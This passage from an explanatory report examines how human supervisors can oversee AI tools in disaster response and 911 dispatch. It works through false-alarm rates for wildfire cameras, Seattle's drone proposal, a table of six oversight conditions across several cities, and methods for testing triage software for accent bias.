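Supervision is easier in disaster response when the software can show its evidence. A hypothetical network of 500 cameras watching for wildfire smoke, each taking a picture every minute for 12 hours a day, would produce 360,000 pictures daily. If the software wrongly reported smoke in one picture out of 10,000, it would raise 36 false alarms a day. With two real fires that day, only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine, a much worse ratio than in Copenhagen.

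Yet these alarms could be more useful than Copenhagen's, because each one arrives with the picture that triggered it. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to tell smoke from fog or dust, she can check all 38 alarms in under 13 minutes, without knowing how the software recognises smoke. On a dusty day with ten times as many false alarms, checking takes about two hours, which is still manageable if the alarms don't all come at once. But she sees only the pictures the software flags, so she can't correct it when it misses a fire.

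Drones can give supervisors a similar view of a disaster, though the images may not be kept for investigators. In *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire, medical and rescue responses* (2026), the Seattle Fire Department asks for up to three drones to film fires, water rescues and the aftermath of earthquakes. The proposal doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence of how well AI works in a disaster, but it is an example of public review. The department published a draft impact report, held four public meetings and invited comments, none of which it had done for the 911 prompts.

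The drones will stream live video to fire staff without recording it. This protects the privacy of people on the ground and is sensible while staff are only watching the video. If the department later added software to spot survivors in the water, investigators would need a recording to find out why the software had missed someone.

### The six conditions applied

"Unknown" in this table means that none of the evidence above settles the point. For New Orleans, that is true of all six conditions.

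| Condition | Copenhagen trial | Seattle's live prompts | Craighead County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information is visible | Partly: an alert without reasons | A prompt; reasons unknown | The wrong instruction was visible |
| The information is faithful | No explanation to test | Unknown | Unknown |
| The supervisor notices mistakes | Dispatchers missed 22 of 318 flagged cardiac arrests | Unknown | Yes, at least once |
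| There is time and a means to correct them | Yes: dispatchers could ignore alerts | Yes before the transfer; doubtful afterwards | Reported for repair; effect on the caller unknown |
| A record remains | Yes: calls, alert times and diagnoses | Partial: the city records calls but does not track waits | Unknown |
| Someone answers for the outcome | Unknown for individual mistakes | Partly: the council asked questions, but has no outcome data | Unknown |

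The University of Washington's evaluation could answer several open questions about Seattle. The most reliable method would be to hide half of the prompts at random, as Copenhagen did, and follow every caller the software flagged, including those who never went to the nurse line. Evaluators would need to know who turned out to need an ambulance, how long it took to arrive and who ended up in hospital. AMR would have to supply the waiting times.

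Testing for bias takes more data. Suppose 2% of transferred callers urgently need an ambulance, and evaluators want to know whether the figure is 4% for callers with a particular accent. They would need about 1,140 transferred callers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many from a small language community could take years.

A faster test is to have actors with different accents read the same script, play the recordings to an offline copy of the software and count the prompts. An investigator would use the same method after an accident, changing one input at a time. The test puts no caller at risk, so the department could have run it before the first live prompt in December 2023.
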